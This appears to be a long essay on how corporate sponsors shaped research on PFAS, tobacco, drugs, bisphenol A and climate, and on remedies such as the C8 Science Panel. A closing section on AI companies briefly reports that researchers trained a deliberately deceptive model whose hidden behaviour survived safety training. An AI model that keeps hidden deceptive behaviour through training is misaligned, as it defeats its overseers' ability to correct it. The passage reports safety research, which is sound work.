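DuPont moved its female employees away from C8 in 1981 but did not tell them about the two babies with birth defects. In a staff memo that April, the company said it knew of "no evidence of birth defects caused by C-8 at DuPont". This may have been literally true, because nobody had established the cause, but a pregnant employee would still have wanted to know about the babies.

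DuPont tested drinking water near Washington Works in the 1980s. It had set itself a limit of one part per billion of PFOA for community drinking water. By 1987, according to the EPA, the company understood that water in nearby homes was above that limit, and further tests in 1988 and 1991 confirmed it. Gaber and colleagues write that regulators already knew about PFOA in the local aquifer by 1991. DuPont had not reported the levels in people's tap water. In a press release it drafted that year, the company wrote that PFOA had no known ill effects on people at the levels detected.

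### How long the results stayed inside

| Result | When the company had it | When outsiders got it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged livers in rats (DuPont) | 1961 | In litigation that began in 1998 | At least 37 years |
| C8 "highly toxic when inhaled" (DuPont) | By 1970 | In litigation that began in 1998 | At least 28 years |
| PFOS in the general public's blood (3M) | By 1977 | EPA in 1998, the press in 2000 | 21 to 23 years |
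| Monkey studies (3M) | 1978 | EPA in 2000 | 22 years |
| PFOA passing from mother to unborn child (DuPont) | 1981 | EPA in 2001, from a lawyer | Nearly 20 years |
| Tap water above DuPont's own limit | 1987 | EPA in 2001, from a lawyer | About 14 years |

The first two rows show how long DuPont's documents stayed private, but scientists could learn of the hazard before the documents became public. From the 1980s on, about two decades after Hood's report, researchers published animal studies showing that PFOA and similar chemicals damaged the liver.

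To measure the delay more systematically, Gaber and colleagues read all 39 documents in a collection at the University of California, San Francisco, dating from 1961 to 2006, and searched a medical database for studies of PFAS toxicity published up to 2002. Only 66 of the 595 search results were from before 1980. Comparing the documents with the published studies, they found that the companies had several studies showing harm at least 21 years before similar findings became public.

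The paper's summary also claims that industry knew by 1970 that PFAS were toxic, "forty years before the public health community". This is less convincing than the 21-year figure because it appears to compare a finding about the toxicity of C8 with the C8 Science Panel's work on human disease, which was published from 2011 onward. DuPont could not have known in 1970 that PFOA caused kidney cancer in people, because nobody had done the research.

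The researchers also checked the documents for six methods that other industries have used to influence science. They found four, mainly keeping unfavourable research private, and concluded that the companies had relied more on silence than on creating doubt. The 39 documents came from Robert Bilott, a lawyer who had sued DuPont and obtained tens of thousands of its internal papers. A small collection like this can prove that a company knew something by a certain date, but not how often it published bad news or that it avoided the other two methods.

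One of those methods was paying for favourable research, and 3M's files contain possible examples. In 2001 Geary Olsen, a 3M epidemiologist, wrote a draft report showing that workers with more PFOA in their blood had higher cholesterol and triglycerides (a type of fat). He and his colleagues published a version in 2003 that put this finding in the 19th paragraph and called the effect minimal. They reported no substantial changes "consistent with the known toxicological effects" of the chemicals. 3M told Type Investigations that PFOA had lowered cholesterol in rats, so the workers' higher cholesterol did not match the known effects. If so, the published sentence was accurate, but readers could easily take it to mean that nothing had changed. 3M denied distorting or suppressing any evidence and pointed out that it had eventually given the draft to the EPA.

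### Kris Hansen's blood samples

In 1997 Jim Johnson, a senior scientist at 3M, asked Kris Hansen, a chemist who had worked there for about a year, to check a strange result from an outside laboratory. The laboratory was measuring PFOS in the blood of 3M's workers and had also found a contaminant in the Red Cross blood it used for comparison. Hansen tested more samples and found PFOS in all of them. When she told Johnson, he said, "This changes everything," and shut his office door. He soon took early retirement.

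Hansen told ProPublica that her managers kept suggesting she had made a mistake. She cleaned the laboratory, checked her syringes and test tubes, and repeated the work at the company that made her equipment. She tested blood from hundreds of people in several states, and every sample contained PFOS. In 1998 Olsen brought her vials of blood that also tested positive, then told her the blood was from his horse. He seemed to think this discredited her method, but many animals turned out to have PFOS in them.

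She needed blood from people who had not been exposed, which Kehoe had looked for in Mexico without success. Some samples collected in rural China in the 1980s and 1990s contained no PFOS, and neither did blood drawn before 3M began making it. Swedish samples from 1957 and 1971 did contain it. If her equipment had been contaminating the samples, the blood from before 3M's production would also have tested positive.

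Richard Newmark, another 3M scientist, then told Hansen that his laboratory had identified PFOS in human blood in the 1970s and that company lawyers had urged the lab not to admit this. When she reported the conversation to her new boss, Dale Bacon, he told her to type up her notes and, as she remembers it, not to email them. In early 1999 she presented her results to 3M's chief executive and other managers, who mostly wanted to know who had asked her to do the research. Afterwards, she says, Bacon told her to run only the tests a supervisor requested, share the data only with that supervisor and not ask what the results meant.

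3M reported Hansen's findings to the EPA in May 1998 and again a year later, without telling her. In the first letter, the company said that PFOS was in blood samples from around the country and that the levels in workers caused "no adverse effects", but it left out the animal studies from the 1970s. The EPA therefore knew about the exposure but not the toxicity research. Hansen, who had measured the exposure, did not know about that research either. She kept telling people that PFOS was safe, because the company's medical director said so, until she looked up its effects in 2021.

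Much of this story depends on what Hansen remembered more than 20 years later. Bacon told ProPublica he didn't remember the details, and Newmark didn't remember her at all. But her typed notes of the meeting with Newmark are among the records Minnesota later released, and Johnson's account closely matched hers. He said he had found PFOS in blood from the general public in the 1970s, and had arranged the 1997 tests because "it was time", knowing what the outside laboratory would find. He described himself as a "loyal soldier" who had tried to persuade executives to stop making PFOS but did not want to get fired.

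Johnson kept quiet, apparently without anyone needing to forbid him to speak. He hired a laboratory that would find the evidence and left a junior colleague to deal with the reaction.

### Richard Purdy's resignation

Richard Purdy, who studied the effects of chemicals on wildlife for 3M, had more experience and complained more openly. In 1998 he found PFOS in wild eaglets that had never left the nest. They could only have got it from the fish their parents caught, which meant it was moving up the food chain. He calculated that seals and killer whales might carry enough PFOS to harm them, and he wanted 3M to tell the EPA.

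3M's medical director, Larry Zobel, told Minnesota Public Radio's *Toxic Traces* (2005) that the company wanted final, validated data before it sent anything in. The concern was reasonable, because Purdy's calculation depended on a preliminary measurement of PFOS in fish meal. A company committee asked for a better measurement, but three months later nobody had made one. Purdy accused managers of using one plan after another to delay the research. A company lawyer wrote in 1999 that he saw no need to test Purdy's hypothesis "within any particular time frame".

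3M had also decided in advance what some of its research should show. Its 1998 plan for publishing the blood results called for presenting them in a context demonstrating "no medical or scientific basis to attribute any adverse health effects to 3M products".

On 28 March 1999 Purdy resigned, calling PFOS "the most insidious pollutant since PCB" (PCBs are persistent industrial chemicals that Congress had banned). He sent his letter, *Rich Purdy's resignation* (1999), to several managers and two EPA officials. He complained that 3M had told the agency only that PFOS was in the blood of animals, without mentioning that they were eaglets whose parents fished in remote lakes, which was why the finding mattered. ICI's statement that vinyl chloride had caused "some tumors" in rats was similarly incomplete.

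Purdy also wrote that 3M had told staff not to write down their thoughts about the chemicals or discuss them by email, because lawyers might obtain the records in a lawsuit. He told Minnesota Public Radio that managers had made staff stamp everything "attorney-client privilege". Zobel also remembered the stamp, but said that 3M had used it only briefly and with little effect. A rule against putting thoughts in writing makes it harder for scientists to criticise one another's ideas, even if the company never destroys a document.

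After sending the letter, Purdy changed his mind about resigning. Maureen Ash wrote to 3M about his decision to stay, and on 21 April the company replied that it respected his expertise and point of view (3M, 1999). He left in February 2000, after 19 years. In 1999 he had been one of 3M's harshest critics, but five years after leaving he spoke proudly of its research and thought it had eventually done the right thing. He compared 3M to a driver who runs a stop sign, realises it and stops, and said DuPont had just kept going.

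### What the companies say

3M's main defence is that its workers were healthy despite having large amounts of the chemicals in their blood, so small amounts should be safe. Zobel said that some workers had 60 to 1,000 times as much in their blood as the general public, and that the company could not connect any illness to the chemicals.

The argument has some merit, but 3M mostly studied adult men who were well enough to work. Studies of these workers could not show what PFOS did to a foetus or to a child's immune system. The 1926 committee on leaded gasoline had the same problem, since it also examined only working men. Some of 3M's worker studies did find differences, including Gilliland's on immune cells and Olsen's on cholesterol.

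3M also says that Minnesota released a small set of documents that people have taken out of context, and that the company "acted reasonably and responsibly". When TIME asked about the research by Gaber and colleagues, 3M said that most of the documents were already public and that it had responded to mischaracterisations of them before. DuPont de Nemours told the magazine that it was a new company, established in 2019, and had never made PFOA or PFOS. It would not comment on the earlier company's conduct.

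### A farmer's lawsuit and two penalties

The documents began to come out through a lawsuit over sick cattle. In 1998 Wilbur Tennant, a West Virginia farmer, told the lawyer Robert Bilott that waste from a DuPont site was poisoning his cows. They foamed at the mouth, their teeth turned black, and more than a hundred died. Bilott sued DuPont and obtained its internal papers, which showed PFOA in the farm's water. DuPont settled the case in 2001.

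On 6 March that year Bilott sent the EPA copies of many of the papers, including the 1981 cord blood results and the tap-water tests. According to the EPA's memorandum, he got them through a class action by local residents. But Gaber and colleagues date that lawsuit to 2002, so the papers probably came from the Tennant case.

3M had started disclosing more by then. In June 1999 it agreed with the EPA to audit its own compliance with the reporting law, and in 2000 it gave the agency hundreds of documents, including the monkey studies. In May 2000 it announced that it would stop making PFOS and PFOA. 3M called the decision voluntary, though an EPA official said the agency had been ready to take PFOS off the market. A company executive told the press that finding PFOS in blood banks had been a "complete surprise".

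The EPA took action against DuPont in 2004. Its complaint accused the company of failing to volunteer the cord blood results and of omitting them from its June 1997 reply to the agency's request, made the month before, for "known toxicological information" about PFOA. The EPA also accused DuPont of not reporting blood tests of twelve people who lived near the plant. Their PFOA levels ranged from 15.7 to 128 ppb, or about 3 to 26 times the national average. Bilott had sent the agency the residents' results as well.

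The EPA's memorandum explains how it valued the cord blood violation. The maximum fine was $25,000 a day, and later $27,500, from June 1981 to March 2001. This came to $183.8 million. DuPont had several arguments that could have reduced it:

- The human data only confirmed animal results that the company had already submitted. If a judge had agreed that withholding them did not directly disrupt the EPA's work, the maximum would have been $6.1 million.
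- A five-year limit on civil penalties applied. That could have cut the fine to $16.6 million or ruled it out altogether.

DuPont could also argue that the EPA had waived some penalties for unreported tap-water tests. In 1991 the agency had invited chemical companies to audit their old records and settle past violations, but the judge had trouble understanding its instructions.

DuPont and the EPA settled all eight charges in December 2005 for $16.5 million, made up of a $10.25 million fine and $6.25 million for environmental projects. DuPont did not admit guilt or liability, according to the Los Angeles Times' *DuPont Settles Charges That It Hid Toxic Risk Data*. An EPA official called it the largest civil administrative penalty the agency had ever obtained. DuPont reported revenue of about $1 billion a year from products involving PFOA, so the settlement equaled about six days of sales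 of those products.

3M paid much less than DuPont, agreeing in April 2006 to a penalty of $1,521,481 for 244 violations, or about $6,200 each. EPA's *3M Company Settlement* (2006) explains that the audit behind the penalty covered all the company's regulated chemicals, though news reports often describe it as a fine for hiding PFAS research. The violations included late reports of substantial risks and failures to give notice of new chemicals. 3M had disclosed the violations itself, and it neither admitted nor denied breaking the law.

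Most of the evidence about 3M came out later. Minnesota sued the company in 2010 over polluted water and settled in 2018 for $850 million. The state then released thousands of internal records, some of them sealed since a 2005 lawsuit. A lawsuit by cities and towns produced more records, including a 1991 report on how to measure PFOS in body fluids. Johnson had written the report and sent it to Bacon six years before Hansen began her tests.

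3M agreed to pay those water systems up to $12.5 billion. It has since agreed to pay New Jersey up to $450 million, according to NonToxicLab (2026), a consumer website. Settlements can fund water filters but leave no court ruling on what the company knew. An earlier Minnesota case reached a jury, which found for 3M after the judge barred any discussion of the chemicals' health effects.

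## Measuring and limiting sponsors' influence on research, 1976 to the 2020s

To measure how much sponsors usually affect research, researchers collect many studies of one question, sort them by who paid, and compare the answers. The company files on asbestos and PFAS can't provide this measurement. The comparisons usually show a funding effect, but its size varies enormously between subjects, and researchers still have to work out what causes it.

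### Tobacco money and second-hand smoke

American cigarette companies promised in January 1954 to pay for research into smoking and health. They did so for more than forty years, mainly through what became the Council for Tobacco Research. By the 1980s they were also worried about research on secondhand smoke.

In *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (1998), Barnes and Bero collected 106 reviews published between 1980 and 1995. Two assessors graded the quality of each review without knowing who had written it or what Barnes and Bero were testing. Thirty-nine of the reviews concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, and authors with links to the tobacco industry had written 29 of those.

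Authors with tobacco links wrote 31 of the reviews, and 29 of these (94%) found no harm, compared with 10 of the 75 reviews (13%) by everyone else. The odds of a "not harmful" conclusion were therefore about 94 times as high in the first group (29 to 2, compared with 10 to 65). After adjusting for the articles' quality, peer review, topic and year, Barnes and Bero estimated that the odds were 88.4 times as high. The true figure could plausibly lie anywhere from 16 to 477, because only two of the industry-linked reviews reached a different conclusion, so it is safer to call the association very large than to quote 88.

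This is unusually strong evidence of a funding effect because the reviews all covered the same body of research. Companies testing different drugs may have good reasons for reaching different results, but that explanation is much weaker for reviewers summarising the same literature. However, the study can't show that money changed anyone's mind. The companies may have looked for scientists who already doubted the danger, which is the industrial selection that Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe. A health official relying on these reviews would have been misled either way.

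The companies agreed to close the Council in their 1998 settlement with American states. Some journals refuse to consider tobacco-funded research. Iso, Matsuo and colleagues (2018) announced this policy for theirs in *New Policy of the Journal of Epidemiology*. The industry has found other outlets, and *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* concludes that it is increasingly involved in research. A ban makes sense for an industry with this history, but it would be a poor general rule. A journal that rejected all industry-funded research would have had to turn away Gardner's asbestos experiments on mice and Maltoni's vinyl chloride experiments.

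### Drug trials and a risk ratio of 1.27

The funding effect in medicine is much smaller, and researchers have measured it far more thoroughly. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues, combined 75 papers that each compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with other studies. Together these papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Industry-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to find that the sponsor's product worked.

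If 55 of every 100 independent trials favour the product, a ratio of 1.27 means that about 70 of every 100 industry trials would favour it. The uncertainty in the ratio (1.17 to 1.37) gives a range of about 64 to 75. At 70, the industry trials would have 15 more favourable results per 100 than the independent ones, or about one in five of their favourable results. But the ratio doesn't show which 15 these are, or that anything was wrong with them.

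The gap was wider for authors' conclusions, at 1.34, although Cochrane rated this evidence as low quality. Industry-sponsored papers were also less likely to have conclusions that matched their results. If 90 of every 100 independent papers had matching conclusions, about 75 of every 100 industry papers would. A doctor can avoid some of this problem by reading an industry trial's results and skipping the authors' summary.

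Cochrane could establish much less about side effects. Only four papers compared how often industry and independent studies reported favourable results on harms, and the ratio was 1.37, with an uncertainty range of 0.64 to 2.93. Industry studies might therefore be much more reassuring about harm than independent ones, or somewhat less. This seriously limits how well the drug evidence can be applied to toxicology, which is the study of harm.

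The main estimate has been fairly stable. *Impact of Industry Sponsorship on Research Outcomes* describes an earlier edition of the Cochrane review, which found a ratio of 1.24 from papers covering 1,588 studies. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* examined 409 trials with industry funding. The results favoured the sponsor in 92% of the trials funded by industry alone and in 80% of those with mixed funding. The most cited trials are likely to include more successes than a typical sample would.

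### Why an association does not prove bias

Company studies can get better results for innocent reasons. A firm that has spent years developing drugs should be able to tell which ones are promising, and it will spend its money testing those. It may also run better trials. Cochrane found no difference between industry and independent studies in how they assigned patients to treatments or followed them up, and industry studies were more likely to properly blind patients and doctors to who was getting which drug.

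Still, Lundh and colleagues concluded that standard checks of a trial's quality do not detect an industry bias. That is plausible, because a perfectly blinded trial can still compare a new drug with a weak one. But their method couldn't separate the effect of such unfair comparisons from that of a company's skill at picking good drugs.

Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, found a way to separate a sponsor's influence from the quality of its drug. She looked at pairs of psychiatric drugs that had been compared in several trials, with different companies or public bodies paying. Because the drugs are the same, a difference between the trials can't come from one sponsor having backed a better drug. For example, Wyeth, which made the antidepressant Effexor, funded 14 trials comparing it with Eli Lilly's Prozac, and Effexor did better in 12 of them. It did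 better in only one of the three trials with other funding.

Across all the drugs, a product appeared 49% more effective when its manufacturer was involved in the trial. Its advantage over the other treatments in the trial rose from 0.35 to 0.52 standard deviations (a measure of how widely results vary). Oostrom found little in the trials to explain this. Doses, trial lengths and patients' ages were similar whoever paid, although she could only check the features that researchers had recorded.

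Selective publication caused most of the effect. Trials were more likely to be published if the sponsor's drug had done well, and when Oostrom added unpublished trials to her data, the sponsorship effect shrank. A sponsor can therefore run every trial honestly and still leave doctors with a misleading literature. Oostrom also found that companies test more effective drugs and choose weaker comparison drugs. Some of Cochrane's 1.27 therefore probably comes from good judgement about which drugs to test, and some from comparisons or omissions that make the product look better than it is.

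Industry money doesn't always push estimates upwards. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* found that in animal studies of statins, which lower cholesterol, independent researchers reported larger benefits than industry did. A possible explanation is that a company at this stage needs to know whether the drug works. An average late-stage human trial costs $35 million, according to a figure Oostrom cites, so a falsely promising result in mice could be expensive. Even so, the conclusions of 18 of the 19 industry papers favoured the statin, compared with 21 of the 28 independent papers.

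Even when readers know who paid for a study, they often can't tell how involved the sponsor was. *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons* examined 192 statin trials, of which 95 declared industry funding. Only 20 of those 95 described the sponsor's role, and in 19 of them the sponsor had helped with the work, for example by supplying the drug, analysing the data or writing the paper.

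### Bisphenol A and the rules of good laboratory practice

The argument over bisphenol A (BPA) shows that study results can be hard to interpret even when they split completely by funder. Manufacturers use BPA to make polycarbonate plastic and the lining of food cans, and small amounts get into food. BPA can act like the hormone oestrogen, and scientists disagree about whether the tiny doses people swallow do any harm.

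*An extensive new literature concerning low-dose effects of bisphenol A* (vom Saal and Hughes, 2005) counted 115 animal studies of low doses. Of the 104 government-funded studies, 94 reported significant effects, but none of the 11 industry-funded studies did. If each industry study had also had a 90% chance of finding an effect, the chance of all 11 finding nothing would have been one in a hundred billion. Luck can't explain the difference, so either the industry studies missed a real effect or many of the government-funded ones reported effects that weren't there.

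Regulators tended to trust the industry studies, partly because these followed good laboratory practice (GLP), a set of government rules on record-keeping, equipment and staff. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) introduced the rules in 1978 after investigators found widespread misconduct at private testing laboratories. The worst offender was Industrial Bio-Test. The EPA told 235 chemical companies to re-examine more than 4,000 of the laboratory's tests, and three men from the laboratory were convicted in 1983 of doctoring data.

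*Why Public Health Agencies Cannot Depend on Good Laboratory Practices* (Myers, vom Saal and colleagues, 2008) argues that these rules make an experiment harder to falsify but do not make it more sensitive. One industry study used a strain of rat that responded to synthetic oestrogen only at more than 100 times the dose women take in a contraceptive pill. A laboratory could record every detail of such an experiment correctly and still have little chance of detecting a weak oestrogen like BPA. The choice of animal had also mattered decades earlier in tests of DuPont's dye chemicals, when dogs developed tumours but rabbits mostly did not.

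Rochelle Tyl, who had led the most prominent of the criticised studies, defended them in *Basic Exploratory Research versus Guideline-Compliant Studies Used for Hazard Evaluation* (Tyl 2009). Her mouse experiment tested six doses of BPA over two generations, with 28 animals of each sex in every group. An influential early report of harm, from vom Saal's own laboratory, had found enlarged prostates in groups of six or seven males. Two larger studies had failed to reproduce that result. Small experiments that look for many new kinds of effect are likely to produce some false alarms, especially if researchers don't publish the ones that find nothing. Tyl also pointed to a large rat study, funded by the Japanese health ministry, that found no effects at low doses.

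Much of the disagreement was over how to interpret those two failed replications. Both had included a positive control, a substance that should produce the effect if the experiment is working. The control was DES, a powerful synthetic oestrogen, and it had no effect on the mice either. Myers and colleagues concluded that the experiments had failed and provided no evidence about BPA. Tyl answered that vom Saal had recommended the dose of DES, and that nobody had reproduced his finding that so little of it enlarged the prostate. On her account, the experiments worked and the original finding was wrong. Myers and colleagues said that another laboratory had reproduced the effects of oestrogens on the mouse prostate.

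Tyl's own mice did respond to their positive control, natural oestrogen mixed into their food, but Myers and colleagues thought the dose was far too high. BPA is often about 1,000 times weaker than natural oestrogen, so they would not have expected these mice to react to less than 10 milligrams of BPA per kilogram a day, far more than people swallow. Tyl replied that she had seen some effects at a tenth of the control dose, and that animals need more of a hormone when they eat it than when researchers inject it. People eat BPA too, and the gut and liver inactivate more than 95% of it before it reaches the general circulation.

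Myers and colleagues are right that GLP can't guarantee a sensitive experiment, and regulators shouldn't have used it as a shortcut for deciding which studies to believe. But the small academic studies could still be wrong. The US government later tried to settle the matter with a joint programme, CLARITY-BPA, in which the FDA ran a large GLP study and university scientists examined animals from the same experiment. In 2018 the FDA reported minimal effects, while several of the university teams reported changes at the lowest dose, and the programme did not settle which changes count as harm.

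European regulators have since moved towards the critics' position. In 2023 the European Food Safety Authority cut its tolerable daily intake of BPA from 4 micrograms per kilogram of body weight to 0.2 nanograms, a 20,000-fold reduction, though Germany's risk-assessment agency disputed the calculation.

### ExxonMobil's climate projections

Exxon's climate scientists did not always find what suited their employer, although comparing studies by funder can suggest that company scientists do. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes reviewed 32 internal documents and 72 scientific publications from the company and found 16 projections of global temperature, made between 1977 and 2003. They compared each projection with the warming later observed and counted it as accurate if the difference was within the margin of uncertainty.

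Depending on the test, 63 to 83% of the projections were accurate. The average projected warming was 0.20°C per decade, about the same as in independent scientists' projections. Company scientists also rejected the idea of a coming ice age and correctly expected human-caused warming to become detectable around 2000, give or take five years. Meanwhile, the company publicly exaggerated the uncertainty, disparaged climate models and suggested that scientists had once expected global cooling.

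Of the 12 Exxon documents containing projections, seven were internal memos and five were peer-reviewed papers that anybody could read. Bak-Coleman and colleagues are therefore only partly right to cite this as a case in which a company chose not to disclose what it had found. Exxon's scientists published in journals from the early 1980s, which makes the case quite different from 3M's monkey studies or Gardner's mouse studies. The public was far more likely to see the company's advertisements than a modelling paper, so Exxon could publish accurate research and still leave most people with the wrong impression.

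Two of the three researchers have given expert input to lawsuits against oil companies and have supported campaigns urging investors to sell their shares in those companies. ExxonMobil denies that it misled the public. The temperature comparison is fairly well protected from bias on either side, because anyone can check the old graphs against the thermometer records. The sample is less well protected, because it contains only documents that the company released or journalists obtained.

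### Four remedies

Governments, journals and courts have tried several methods of limiting sponsors' influence, and people now propose adapting some of these methods for AI. The four below each take a different power away from the company but leave it some control.

| Remedy | What the company loses | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| TSCA section 8(e), 1976 | The right to keep evidence of a substantial risk from the government | Whether to do the research, and the first judgement of what is "substantial" |
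| Health Effects Institute, 1980 | Choice of researchers, ownership of the data, approval of publication | The option to stop paying |
| Trial registration, from 2005 | The ability to hide a trial, or to change its aims unnoticed | The choice of drug, comparison and patients |
| C8 Science Panel, 2005 | All control over the research, and the right to dispute its main findings in court | Arguments about what made a particular person ill |

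#### The duty to report substantial risks

Section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 requires a company to tell the EPA immediately if it obtains information reasonably supporting the conclusion that its chemical presents a substantial risk, unless it knows that the agency has already been told. The duty covers unpublished animal tests as well as illnesses among workers. In principle, a company cannot keep evidence of such a risk private even if it owns the study.

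In practice the company first decides which results it must report, as 3M did with its PFAS results in 1978. The clearest evidence of poor compliance came from the EPA's amnesty in 1991. The agency offered reduced fines, capped at $1 million per company, to firms that searched their files for reports they should have sent. More than 100 companies responded with over 10,000 studies and reports. Some described minor effects and were sent only as a precaution, but the EPA was seeing much of the material for the first time, about fifteen years after the law took effect. DuPont and 3M both later paid penalties for failing to submit reports on time.

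Reports sent to the government also did not always reach the public in a useful form. For years companies could keep the chemical's name confidential in the published version of a report, which made the warning nearly useless to anyone exposed to the chemical. The EPA began rejecting many of these confidentiality claims in 2010, but it later stopped posting reports. In November 2021 the news site The Intercept found that the EPA had received at least 1,240 reports since January 2019 and had made only one public. The EPA said it had lacked the staff and money, and it resumed posting in 2022.

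#### Joint funding at the Health Effects Institute

The EPA and the motor industry set up the Health Effects Institute in Boston in 1980 to study the effects of vehicle emissions on health. Each side pays about half of its core budget, but neither can choose the scientists or hold back a report. One committee of outside experts selects and oversees the studies, and a second committee that had no part in choosing them reviews the results. The institute publishes the results of every study, including those that found no effect, with the second committee's commentary.

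This arrangement is close to the continuing research under the Surgeon General that the 1926 committee on leaded gasoline asked for, except that industry shares the cost. Unlike Kehoe's laboratory, it doesn't depend on one man's judgement.

The Health Effects Institute's hardest test came in the late 1990s. A Harvard study had followed about 8,000 adults in six American cities and found that people in the most polluted city died at a rate 26% higher than those in the cleanest. When the EPA used this to justify new limits on fine particles in 1997, industry groups and members of Congress demanded the raw data. Harvard had promised the participants confidentiality, so it asked the institute, which got half its money from vehicle makers, to organise an independent check. The institute chose a team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa, which audited the records and redid the analysis.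 In 2000 the team reported a figure of 28%, confirming one of the most important findings against vehicle exhaust and other sources of soot.

The institute has also made mistakes. A study it funded of air pollution and daily deaths in 90 American cities overstated the effect because the researchers had relied on a default setting in a common statistics program. They discovered the error themselves in 2002 and lowered their estimate of the rise in deaths from 0.41% to 0.27% for each additional 10 micrograms of particles per cubic metre. The institute published the corrections along with reanalyses of other studies that had used the same software.

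The model depends on both sides continuing to pay, and no law obliges a manufacturer to join. Motor manufacturers had a reason to join because the Clean Air Act required them to show that their new emission controls did not create unreasonable risks, and the EPA was more likely to believe evidence from a source it had helped to design. An industry without such a requirement would have less reason to give up control of its research.

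#### Registering clinical trials

If most of the sponsorship effect comes from trials going unpublished, the obvious remedy is to register every trial publicly before anyone knows the result. In 2005 the leading medical journals began refusing to publish trials that had not been registered in advance. A 2007 law required sponsors of many trials in the United States to register them on a government website, ClinicalTrials.gov, and to post the results, usually within a year of collecting the main data.

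Registration seems to have helped. Oostrom found that the sponsorship effect was significantly smaller after the journals' rule, and smaller among registered trials than unregistered ones. In *Preregistration and Credibility of Clinical Trials*, Decker and Ottaviani (2023) found a suspicious jump, among trials without advance registration, in the number of results with p-values just below 0.05, the threshold journals and regulators usually use for significance. This suggests selective reporting, because honest results should not cluster on one side of an arbitrary threshold. Neither study is an experiment, though, and attitudes to openness were changing in the same years, which may explain part of the improvement.

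Sponsors have often failed in their duty to post results. In a 2020 paper in *The Lancet*, Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre of the University of Oxford found that sponsors had reported results on time for 41% of the 4,209 trials whose results were due, and for 64% when late reports were included. The law allowed fines of $10,000 a day, but the FDA had never imposed one. It sent its first formal notice of noncompliance in April 2021.

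The odds of reporting by the deadline were about three times as high for companies as for universities and hospitals. Large drug companies have departments for regulatory paperwork, which a professor running one trial usually lacks. An independent researcher with no financial reason to hide a disappointing result may still never get round to publishing it.

Even with full compliance, outsiders couldn't recheck most trials, because the posted results are summaries. Only five of the 409 prominent industry-funded trials from 2019 to 2022 had data available to others. Registration also doesn't prevent a company from choosing a weak comparison drug, though it lets critics see the choice before the results arrive.

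#### The C8 Science Panel

Like Henderson and Hamilton in 1925, the residents who sued DuPont over PFOA in their drinking water needed proof of harm that nobody had yet gathered. Under a settlement that a West Virginia court approved in 2005, the two sides jointly chose three epidemiologists, Tony Fletcher, David Savitz and Kyle Steenland, to look for it. None of the three had worked for either side. DuPont paid for the research but had no say over the methods, the data or publication.

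About 69,000 people answered questions about their health and gave blood, partly because they were paid up to $400 each. The panel combined this survey with medical records, studies of DuPont's workers and estimates of how much PFOA each person had drunk over the years. For each disease, it had to decide whether there was a "probable link", which the settlement defined as a connection that more likely than not existed among the residents.

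Both sides had agreed in advance that if the panel found a probable link, DuPont could no longer deny in court that PFOA could cause that disease in these residents, though it could still argue that something else had made a particular person ill. If the panel found no link, the residents would give up their claims for that disease. The C8 settlement specified what would count as proof and who would decide, both of which Kehoe's 1925 offer had left open.

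By the end of 2012 the panel had found probable links with six conditions: kidney cancer, testicular cancer, thyroid disease, ulcerative colitis, high cholesterol, and high blood pressure in pregnancy. It found no probable link with many more, including diabetes, stroke and birth defects. The mixed results are a good sign, since a panel trying to please either side would probably have reached more one-sided conclusions. About 3,500 people with the six conditions brought claims, which DuPont and its spin-off Chemours settled in 2017 for $671 million.

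This was the most complete transfer of control of the four, and the latest to arrive. DuPont had known since the 1980s that PFOA was in local tap water. The panel then took about seven years, during which some of the residents died. People who had already died or were too ill to take part were harder to study, which could have hidden some of the damage. The findings bound DuPont only for one chemical and one group of residents, and the panel existed only because a lawsuit was strong enough to make the company agree to it. The researchers could detect links with cancers as rare as testicular cancer largely because tens of thousands of people had been drinking the chemical for years.

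## Safety research inside AI companies, 2015 to 2026

AI companies began studying the dangers of their technology before anyone could sue them over it, largely because some of their founders were worried, whereas DuPont gave up control of its PFOA research only after residents sued. OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory whose stated aim was to make advanced AI benefit everyone. The next year, researchers from OpenAI, Google and two universities published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which turned a vague worry about machines with the wrong goals into problems engineers could test, such as how to stop a cleaning robot from knocking over a vase that nobody had told it to avoid.

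DeepMind, a London laboratory Google bought in 2014, built its own safety team over the same years. Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and they say they left to build a company that put safety first, according to Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity*.

Some in-house researchers work on alignment, which means getting a model to do what people intend. Others study the network's internals to see how it reaches its answers, test what a model can do before release, or build tools to monitor it afterwards. Much of this work also improves the product. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, began partly as alignment research and then made chatbots good enough to sell.

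In-house researchers have also looked for unwelcome results. In 2023 a Vox reporter watched Evan Hubinger of Anthropic plan a deceptive version of Claude, the company's model, to test whether standard training could remove the deception. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, warned him not to assume that the training would fail. In January 2024, Hubinger and his colleagues reported that hidden behaviour they had trained into models had survived standard safety training.

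*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney and Guest, 2024) surveyed the technical safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. It singled out three subjects that few of them covered: models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave, the risks of many AI systems interacting, and systems that are safe by design. Company researchers have since published much more on models trained to misbehave.

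Safety researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic work under executives who are also responsible for building the models. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reported that OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, its vice-president of research and safety, in July 2026. A committee of OpenAI's board advises on safety decisions. Google DeepMind's teams belong to a subsidiary of Google. Anthropic's founders agreed to hand control of the board to outside experts with a limited financial stake in the company, but its researchers still work for its managers.

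### How much of the work is inside

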